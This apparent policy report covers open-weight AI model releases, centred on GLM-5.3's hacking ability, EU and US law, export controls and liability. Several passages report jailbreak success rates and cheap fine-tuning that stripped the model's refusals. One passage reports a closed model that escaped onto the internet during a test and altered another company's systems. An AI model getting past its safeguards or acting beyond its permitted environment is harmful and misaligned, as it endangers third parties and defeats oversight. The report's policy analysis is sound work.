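A year later, Z.AI had to decide whether to publish the weights of a far more capable model, GLM-5.3. It had trained the model specifically to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. When Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) quotes the announcement as acknowledging "clear dual-use risks", meaning that the skills that help defenders also help attackers.

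Selected security partners received the model first, in controlled settings. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying weights. Concordia later wrote the framework with Z.AI, so it was not an independent observer.

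Tsinghua and Nankai universities and Chinese security firms such as Qi An Xin and Venustech also helped Z.AI test the model, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Together they found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects, more than 1,000 of them medium or high risk. These trials are good evidence of the model's ability, but they do not establish whether its safeguards would hold. The Hugging Face page lists many capability scores but no safety test results.

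Z.AI had added three safeguards: screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training is part of the weights. According to Axios, Z.AI conceded that it could not control how people modified or used the model after publication.

Soon after GLM-5.3's release, a CAISI assessment of 17 September found it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, as quoted in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, also ran their own simulations, in which simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and benefits if customers distrust open models, but the result fits what CAISI, which has no products to sell, had found with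 GLM-5.2.

In an assessment published on 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This finding agrees with Z.AI's own scores.

The delay gave security partners a short head start, and Z.AI used it to offer a service that scans open-source software for flaws. But the delay was too short for much independent research. NTIA observed of staged releases that research on a model's effects on society takes weeks, months or sometimes years. Anthropic had given only trusted defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model with similar hacking skills that it announced in April 2026. Those defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, and Anthropic could decide how long to keep the restriction. Z.AI could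 also have kept GLM-5.3 closed for longer, but it couldn't restrict access once it published the weights.

### How far do open models trail closed ones?

The gap between open and closed models affects release decisions because it determines which closed models a new open one should be compared with and how long defenders have to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. In July 2026, AISI estimated the gap in hacking ability at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. CAISI's results from the same month are similar.

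| Open model | What the evaluators tested | Comparable closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Long attacks on simulated networks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking, several tests combined (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
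| GLM-5.2 | Overall ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |

AISI considers its result on long attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The networks also have no active defenders, so a model that succeeds there might not be able to break into a well-protected company. AISI does not address biology or other dangers, where the gap may be different.

Open models have improved since. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports the two institutes' joint tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3. In a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. But on the 41 ExploitBench tasks, it never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, which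 is the most serious outcome. The best models did so on 20 tasks on average.

*Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 then came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests of attack-building. On ExploitBench, CAISI had scored Mythos Preview at 57.2 and Z.AI scored its own model at 54.4, although the two used different set-ups. The two models were announced about four months apart. Mythos Preview had been one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. AISI had warned that its July estimate did not predict whether open models would match Mythos Preview, and within weeks of that warning an open model nearly did on this kind of test.

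Open models that trail closed ones by only a few months can be much less capable. By Z.AI's own figures, the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.0 and 76.5 on ExploitBench, well above GLM-5.3. In October, the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had found for an open model, but that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

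### Who can penalise a developer that ignores the norms?

Most developers do not seem to follow the testing norms. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four evaluation approaches that account for the particular risks of open weights. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 through April 2026. Only one family met all four criteria, and most met none. This suggests that tests designed for open weights are still rare, though many of these models are probably too weak to do serious harm.

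Decisions about publishing weights lack an agreed standard and an enforceable consequence, which are two of the four conditions of accountability. Several parties can pressure a developer, but none can force it to delay publication.

Government evaluators can publish what they find. On 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's self-imposed deadline for publishing Kimi K3's weights, the two institutes reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. The institutes had no power to delay the release. The White House's voluntary safety review of new models apparently excludes open-weight ones, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026).

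Hubs have more direct power, because they can refuse to list a model or remove it later. But they struggle to find models that break their rules, as Casper and colleagues point out, and a developer can always distribute its weights elsewhere. A hub would also have a commercial reason to keep a popular model such as GLM-5.3, which people downloaded from Hugging Face 410,074 times in one month.

Other developers have a reason to care, since one serious misuse could turn governments against open models in general, as Transformer warns. But the incentive is weak for each developer, because a careless one gets all the attention and customers from a fast release, while any backlash would hurt the whole field. Business customers could refuse to use models without proper safety tests, but the people most likely to misuse a model would not join them. So only governments can compel testing or delay.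 In August 2026, the Trump administration appeared to be still considering how to regulate open models, according to Axios.

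## What does the law require of those who publish weights?

The European Union and three US states have passed laws that place duties on developers of highly capable AI models, including those who publish the weights. The laws mostly require developers to document and test their models and to report serious incidents. None requires a permit before release. At the federal level, the US has several proposals and a voluntary testing framework that exempts open models.

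### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission enforces these rules, and its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets them, though only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and its developer used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train it. A FLOP is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, and training a model with a billion weights on a large amount of data takes roughly 10^23 of them. The rules therefore cover most well-known open-weight language models.

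The duties fall on the "provider", usually the company that developed the model and offers it in the EU under its own name. Providers of open-source models have fewer duties, unless the model is in the "systemic risk" category, which is for the most advanced models.

| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | No | Yes |
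| Documentation for companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | No | Yes |
| A policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |
| Safety tests, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | Yes |

The exemption exists because open-source models help research and are already fairly transparent. But published weights reveal little about the training data, so the law still requires a copyright policy and a summary of that data.

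The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is less capable than the threshold suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is as capable as the most advanced models.

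It may need that power for distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model. The developer must count the compute used to generate those outputs, unless the outputs are public, but not the compute used to train the larger model. A distilled model can therefore be highly capable and still fall below 10^25 FLOP.

In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. It kept the open-source exemption, which the law firm Mayer Brown still lists among the current rules in *EU AI Act News* (2026).

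### Which licences qualify as open source?

A model qualifies for the exemption only if its licence lets anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute it without payment. The provider must also publish the model's weights, its architecture and information about its use and limitations. The provider does not have to publish the training data or code, so these conditions are easier to meet than the Open Source Initiative's definition.

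The Commission is also more tolerant of safety terms. It accepts restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and don't unfairly target particular users. A responsible-use licence can therefore qualify in principle, although a ban as broad as Llama 2's, which covers the unlicensed practice of any profession, might not be proportionate.

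A licence doesn't qualify if it contains commercial restrictions, such as limiting use to research, banning redistribution, or requiring companies above a certain number of users to obtain a separate licence. Meta's licence sets such a threshold at 700 million monthly users, so models released under it don't qualify. The added clause in Kimi K2.5's licence is harder to classify, because it only requires large companies to credit the model, and the Commission allows attribution requirements.

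A provider also loses the exemption if it charges indirectly. This includes offering the model only on its own website, where people have to view paid advertisements, and collecting people's personal data for anything other than the model's security. The provider may verify who downloads the model as long as it doesn't discriminate, for example by country of origin. The Swiss Apertus project, which records each downloader's agreement to a use policy, would probably qualify for the exemption if it used the records only for security.

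A provider that fails these tests has to write two sets of documents and, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative. This is a modest burden for a company the size of Meta. The duties that matter most for safety apply to models that pose systemic risk, whatever their licence.

### When does a modifier become a provider?

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's practical indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

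A common estimate multiplies the number of weights by the number of tokens in the training data, and the result by six. For a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training data, this gives:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of this compute, or 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. For the same model, that means training on more than 5 trillion additional tokens. O'Brien and colleagues used 300 million tokens to attack their filtered models. Training this model on that many would take about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the threshold.

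Modifiers often don't know how much computing power the original developer used. If they can't estimate it either, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. This can produce odd results for the example model, which is below 10^25 FLOP. A modifier who used 10^23 FLOP and knew nothing about the original training would be well over the fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10^22, but would be far below the threshold if the developer had published its figures.

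Cursor's Composer 2 is one of the few derivatives that probably qualify. The base model accounts for roughly a quarter of the pretraining. If it also accounts for a quarter of the total computing power, Cursor used about three times as much as the original developer, or about nine times the threshold.

The modifications that matter most for safety are usually much cheaper. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) cites a congressional estimate that about $4,400 was enough to cut the refusal rate of the newest open model from Z.AI (Zhipu) from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour and the chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, that money buys about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, around a thousandth of the fallback threshold for a model with systemic risk.

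The Commission could still argue that removing the safeguards significantly changes the systemic risk, which would meet its broader criterion. But a modifier could point to the Commission's FAQ, which says that modifiers become providers specifically when they pass the one-third threshold. The Commission concedes that few modifications may meet that threshold today and describes the threshold as mainly forward-looking.

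A modifier who becomes a provider may still have few duties. For an ordinary model, the duties cover only the modification and include describing the changes and the new data. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier takes on the full set of duties. The Commission's explanation is that the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen such a large change.

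### Can the EU enforce these rules abroad?

A developer that uploads a model to a public hub for download in the EU has placed it on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. The developer, not the hub, is the model's provider. Z.AI and Moonshot therefore have the same duties as the French company Mistral. A foreign developer can avoid these duties by clearly excluding distribution and use in the EU. If it does, any company that builds the model into a product for the EU becomes the model's provider instead.

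Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, order providers to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 15 million euros for companies with worldwide annual turnover of up to 500 million euros, and 3% of turnover for larger companies. A recall could remove a model from hubs and from products sold in the EU, but not from the computers of people who had already downloaded it.

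Collecting a fine from a company with no staff or property in the EU would be difficult. The exemption for open-source models below the systemic-risk level makes this harder, because their foreign publishers don't need a representative in the EU. Enforcement staff are also limited. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July 2026, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

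Early enforcement has focused on developers of closed models. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the first test in October. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Incident reporting will be less informative for open models, because their developers hear about an incident only if someone tells them.

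### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, and each violation can cost them up to 1 million dollars. Developers with lower revenue must still publish a short report with each new model. All covered developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state.

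SB 53 applies to open releases much as it does to other deployments. It defines deployment to include making a model available for others to copy or modify, which covers publishing weights, and it has no open-source exemption.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. Developers rarely report voluntarily whether they have tested a model with the kinds of modifications others might make, but an audit could show this.

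The revenue threshold excludes most start-ups and almost anyone who fine-tunes a downloaded model. A large foreign company such as Alibaba could be covered if it trained a big enough model, but a state would have trouble collecting a fine from a company with no assets in the US.

### The White House testing framework

President Trump signed an executive order on AI risks on 2 June 2026. It allows the government to examine certain models in the 30 days before their release, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). On 4 August, the White House presented companies with a framework for these tests. Developers submit their models voluntarily, and the framework covers only closed US models with the most advanced hacking abilities.

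News reports differ on which open models are exempt. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who described an exemption for open models in general. Xinhua and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) mention only American ones. The difference has little practical effect if the framework covers only closed US models. Xinhua adds that the government may review open models later if their abilities improve sharply.

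The terms of the exemption are hard to check because the framework is secret. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Bot Mutiny reports that the government, responding to a records lawsuit, later withheld all 60 pages it had found, including the seven-page framework.

MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by the chip company Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, which argued that open models promote competition and help smaller businesses. There was also a case for concentrating on the most capable models. Dahlkamp and colleagues noted that open models did not match the best closed ones when the White House presented the framework. But ten days after that presentation, Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, whose hacking ability came close to that of Anthropic's closed Mythos Preview.

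MacCarthy agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but sees no reason to exempt them from safety reviews. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, reached the internet during a security test because of a contractor's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and the fact that more people will be able to run that model is a poor reason to test it less. The usual objection that users can remove safeguards doesn't apply to this kind of fault, because it can cause harm before a developer publishes anything.

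In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026), Hedlin worries more that a ban would leave the market for open models to Chinese developers. He proposes that the federal government commit tens of billions of dollars to pay for American open models, with payment only on delivery of models that meet set standards of performance and safety. Unlike the exemption, this would give developers a financial reason to build stronger safeguards. But the safeguards he has in mind would have to be hard to remove, and researchers have so far had limited success in building them.

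### Proposals aimed at users of Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Bot Mutiny cites a figure of 41% for Chinese models' share of downloads on the leading hub over the previous year. The committees found this use hard to track because a company can download a model without any commercial relationship with its developer.

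The companies examined were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor and Composer 2. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen models in customer support, where an assistant handles about 80,000 interactions a day. DoorDash had authorised and deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it had spent at least $5,000 each.

The report makes 12 recommendations. The main ones are in Bot Mutiny's account and in Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*:

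- Build up American open-weight models.
- Set a standard for recording where a model comes from, and require an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product.
- Bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow waivers, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure.
- Test Chinese models systematically.

A bill of materials would help with accountability. With one, customers would have known from the first day what Composer 2 was built on. It would be less reliable further down the chain, because many derivatives lack proper records and a company can't list an origin it doesn't know.

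The committees compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress later funded a 5-billion-dollar programme to replace that equipment. The comparison is only partly convincing, because models are harder to trace than equipment but often easier to replace. DoorDash told the committees that it could move most uses to another model almost immediately, although replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months.

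The Trump administration has considered a milder measure. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a plan to discourage companies from using Chinese models, without banning them, by requiring companies to disclose that use on their websites. The Treasury and the White House science office had discussed the plan, but it was unclear whether it was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

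Such a rule would need to define what counts as a Chinese model. Thomson Reuters, which owns Reuters, told its reporters that it had "substantially retrained" the Qwen model it uses. Excluding retrained models would leave out Composer 2, but covering every derivative would depend on records that often don't exist. The government would also have to examine its own use of Chinese models, because one federal website had used an Alibaba model to let people search proposed regulations.

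Congress is also considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). All these measures target companies that use models, and none would legally require a Chinese developer to test a model before publishing it.

### Export controls

Governments use export controls to stop technology from reaching certain countries, companies or people. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that these controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

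These controls can be strong while a developer still decides who can use its model. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed official permission to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the US. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers worldwide. A developer cannot switch off copies of a model that others have downloaded. US export rules also generally exclude software and technology that is already published.

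The government can act before weights are published. It could order an American developer to keep its weights private, because publishing them would make them available in every country. It can also restrict the advanced chips that foreign developers use for training, and try to stop those developers from copying closed American models. According to Bot Mutiny, US agencies have concluded that six leading Chinese developers distilled these models on an industrial scale. As of November, the administration had not punished any of them, although the Treasury Secretary had said in July that sanctions were possible.

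Earlier controls don't always work. Z.AI is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to it. It still trained GLM-5.3 and published the weights on Hugging Face, where anyone in the US could download them.

### China's rules

China's government has more direct power over Chinese developers. It has regulated generative AI services since 2023, and its rules apply to both open and closed models. But *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that these rules dealt mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with testing advanced models for unexpected behaviour.

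Chinese policy has generally favoured openness. The House committees quote a State Council directive to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. Such a restriction could keep dangerous weights from being published, whatever its motive, and Beijing could impose it on Z.AI or Moonshot more easily than any other government could.

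### Would permits work?

A permit system would move the release decision from the developer to a government. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers publish advanced models only when there is credible evidence that the risks can be effectively reduced, and that models that prove safer be released more openly. MacCarthy comes closer to a permit system, since he wants Congress to require safety reviews for open and closed models and to ban any model that fails.

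Reviewers would need to fine-tune and attack the model themselves, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Otherwise, they could approve a model that someone then makes dangerous for a few thousand dollars. MacCarthy points out that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation, and that this is no reason to omit safeguards. This is a good argument for requiring safeguards, but it doesn't justify testing the model only with them intact.

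The main objection to permits is that people could still get copies of a banned model from abroad. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who argues that a US ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while criminals elsewhere would download the model anyway. MacCarthy answers that most people get weights from a hub such as Hugging Face or run them on the servers of Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which a US ban could cover. A ban would make the model less attractive and harder to obtain, even if some people still got it.

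How well this answer works depends on the size of the model. GLM-5.3's weights take up about 753 gigabytes at one byte per weight, far more memory than a home computer has. Most users would therefore need to rent servers, and a cloud company could refuse to run the model. But small models fit on a laptop, and a well-funded criminal group or a foreign government can buy its own hardware. A ban would therefore be more effective against ordinary users of large models than against the attackers who worry governments most.

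MacCarthy accepts that US law cannot easily reach servers and companies abroad, so he wants an agreement with China. He argues that the US would have more influence in such talks if it required every model, foreign or domestic, to pass its safety review before entering the American market. Hedlin also wants an agreement, but thinks the US first needs advanced open models of its own, or its proposals will look like an attempt to hold back Chinese companies. The best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones, in the most recent ranking the House committees reviewed. Without China's participation, an American permit system would mainly delay models less capable than those already available for download.

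## Who is liable when an openly released model causes harm?

Fines under the laws on publishing model weights go to public authorities, so someone who wants compensation for harm has to sue. When an openly released model is involved, the easiest party to sue is often a business that built the model into a product or failed to protect the victim's data. The person who misused the model may be impossible to find, and the developer that published it has several good defences. US courts are now deciding how far AI developers are liable, but the leading cases concern ChatGPT and other chatbots that developers run themselves.

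### Negligence, product liability and strict liability

Negligence is carelessness that causes harm. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of reasonable care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm of a kind the law compensates. US courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution (B) with the probability of the harm it would prevent (P) times the size of that harm (L). Skipping the precaution is careless if B < P × L. For example, if a $1 million safety test would reduce the chance of a $500 million harm by one percentage point, it would prevent $5 million in expected harm, so a developer that skips it is careless under this formula.

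Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm from defective products. The defect can be a manufacturing fault, an unsafe design or an inadequate warning. The claimant usually doesn't have to prove negligence, but in many US states a claimant alleging a design defect must show that a safer design was feasible, which is close to proving negligence.

Strict liability means liability without fault. It covers much of product liability, and US law also applies it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. A claimant could argue that publishing a model with strong hacking capabilities is also abnormally dangerous. Unlike blasting, however, publishing weights does harm only through what other people choose to do with them.

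### Is a free download a product?

US courts have typically treated software as a service, so it is unclear whether they will apply strict product liability to language models, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). In Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims over her son's suicide, but only where they concerned the chatbot app's design rather than the ideas in its answers. This ruling would be harder to apply to model weights, because they are a file that needs other software to run, not a finished consumer product like the app.

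It may matter less that the weights are free. The American Law Institute's summary of product liability law, which many US courts follow, also covers businesses that give products away to promote some other commercial activity. A company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid service could fit that description, but a student who uploads a fine-tuned model as a hobby would not.

Some lawyers object to treating AI output as a product. The internet-law scholar Eric Goldman told Michigan Public (2026) that chatbot cases are really about free speech, and questioned whether lawsuits are the right way to regulate speech. US courts have also treated some source code as protected speech, but legal scholars disagree about whether that protection extends to model weights.

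### Did the publisher owe the victim a duty?

People generally have to take reasonable care when their own conduct creates a risk, but US law rarely requires them to control what others do. OpenAI relies on this limit in a case about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

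OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own computers. If the court accepts OpenAI's argument, a developer that never sees what people ask its downloaded model will have an even stronger defence. But a ruling against OpenAI might not help someone who sues over downloaded weights, because the court could base that ruling on OpenAI's access to the gunman's conversations.

Developers that record a model's risks before release will find it harder to deny that misuse was foreseeable. Z.AI acknowledged the risks of GLM-5.3 before publishing it, and OpenAI tested how dangerous gpt-oss could become. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) warns that such records give claimants a "paper trail". A developer that never tested its model has no such records, so the law may discourage the testing that makes releases safer.

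The claimant also has to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. As Nobel and colleagues explain, a developer can argue that it is not to blame for failing to add safeguards that users cannot remove, because doing so is impossible. The claimant could answer that the developer should have filtered the training data, delayed the release or kept the weights private. But if equally capable models were already available, withholding this one would have prevented little harm. This low marginal risk would make P small, so skipping the precaution might not be careless.

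Some losses are hard to recover even from a careless developer. US tort law generally does not compensate purely financial harm, so a company that lost sales during a cyberattack might get nothing. Nearly all open-source licences also disclaim liability, which may prevent a downloader from suing but should not affect a victim who never accepted the licence.

### Does a criminal or a modifier break the chain of causation?

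The claimant has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. If a criminal used an open-weight model, the claimant must find out which one and show that it made a difference. The developer will reply that the criminal could have used another model. This is often plausible, but if courts always accepted it, every developer could escape liability by pointing to the other developers' models.

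The harm must also be closely enough connected to the defendant's conduct, a requirement lawyers call proximate cause. Nobel and colleagues expect developers to argue that the connection ended when they gave up control of the weights. But a crime by someone else doesn't always end the connection. If a landlord ignores a broken lock and a burglar attacks a tenant, a court can hold the landlord liable, because the risk of a break-in is why ignoring the lock was careless. A hacking victim could make the same argument against the developer of the model used in the attack, if the developer released it with strong hacking skills and little testing.

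Liability is harder to judge when someone has modified the model. Removing a model's refusals is inexpensive and developers know that people do it, so a court might treat it as a foreseeable use of published weights. Cursor made much larger changes to Moonshot's base model when it built Composer 2, so it would be difficult to blame Moonshot if Composer 2 had a dangerous new ability. Someone who deliberately removes safeguards and republishes the model is easier to call careless than the original developer. Fault is harder to establish when a modifier weakens the safeguards by accident, because that person is at fault only if a reasonable modifier would have tested for the problem.

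### Can the victim find the defendant and collect?

National Law Review describes a lawsuit by a woman who alleges that an AI chatbot altered photographs to make sexually explicit images of her. She sued only the tool's creator and did not identify the users who had requested the images. If they had run an open-weight model at home, she might never have learned which one.

Claimants may be unable to recover damages even when they know whom to sue. A US court needs a legal basis for hearing a case against a Chinese developer, and a claimant who wins may have to ask a Chinese court to enforce the judgment. Small developers are often easier to sue but may have neither money nor liability insurance, so most claimants will look for a solvent company in their own country to sue.

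### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether people buy it on a device, download it or use it online. US courts are still debating whether software is a product. The new directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs older products, including all the open models discussed so far, but it was never clear whether that directive covered software.

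The new Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Uploading software to a public repository does not by itself count as commercial. Charging for it does, and so does collecting personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

| Situation | Who is liable as manufacturer |
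|---|---|
| Volunteers publish a free open-source model, and someone uses it directly | Nobody under the Directive |
| A company supplies an open-source AI system for a price | The company |
| A firm builds the volunteers' model into a commercial product | The firm, even for defects in the model; not the volunteers |
| A firm substantially modifies an AI product outside the original manufacturer's control and then markets it | The modifying firm |

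The Directive does not make clear whether the exclusion applies to a company such as Z.AI, which gives away weights but sells services based on them, so the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide. It is also unclear whether weights alone are a product, because the Directive covers AI systems but not "mere source code", and a file of weights is neither. A firm that sells a finished chatbot cannot argue that the chatbot is not a product, and European claimants will probably sue that firm first.

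A claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the Directive makes this easier. A court can order the defendant to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the defendant refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

The Directive's main limit is the kind of harm it covers. It entitles individuals to compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data they do not use professionally. A privacy violation or a purely financial loss is not enough by itself. Someone whose bank leaks their records, or who loses money to a fraudulent email, would have to rely on other law.

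Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. Germany's justice ministry, for example, published a draft in September 2025. If a state misses that deadline, a claimant generally cannot use the Directive against a private company, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as possible.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault, which would include most claims about misuse. It would have let courts order providers of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that the defendant's fault caused what the AI system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later did. Victims who claim that a developer was careless therefore still depend on each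 member state's ordinary negligence rules.

### Cases and bills in the United States

In February 2026 a court in San Francisco coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI (National Law Review, *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, 2026). On 1 June Florida's attorney general sued the company and its chief executive for negligence and strict liability, among other claims (National Law Review, *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability*, 2026). Eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares these suits to the states' earlier claims against Meta.

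These cases could settle some questions that also matter for open weights, such as whether a chatbot is a product. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a woman whose husband died in the Florida State shooting has asked the court to reject OpenAI's free-speech defence. But the cases will do less to clarify what a developer owes to people harmed by a copy it cannot monitor.

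The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue under federal law. It would also require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the US to receive legal papers, which would remove one obstacle to suing them. On 30 September 2026, a bipartisan group of senators called for makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when people misuse the models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The senators argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks.

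Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would instead protect developers from some claims over errors that occur when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI in their work. To qualify, developers would have to publish detailed information about their models. The bill would do little for a developer whose model helped a criminal, because it covers only professional use. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

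### Should open-source developers get special protection?

Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that liability should not depend on whether a model is open. Many people assume that publishing something as open source protects the publisher from liability. Choi traces this idea to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that once protected charities from lawsuits. Modern tort law expects charities to take reasonable care like everyone else. Choi argues that donating a model may be generous and very useful to society, but it does not remove the ordinary reasons for requiring care.

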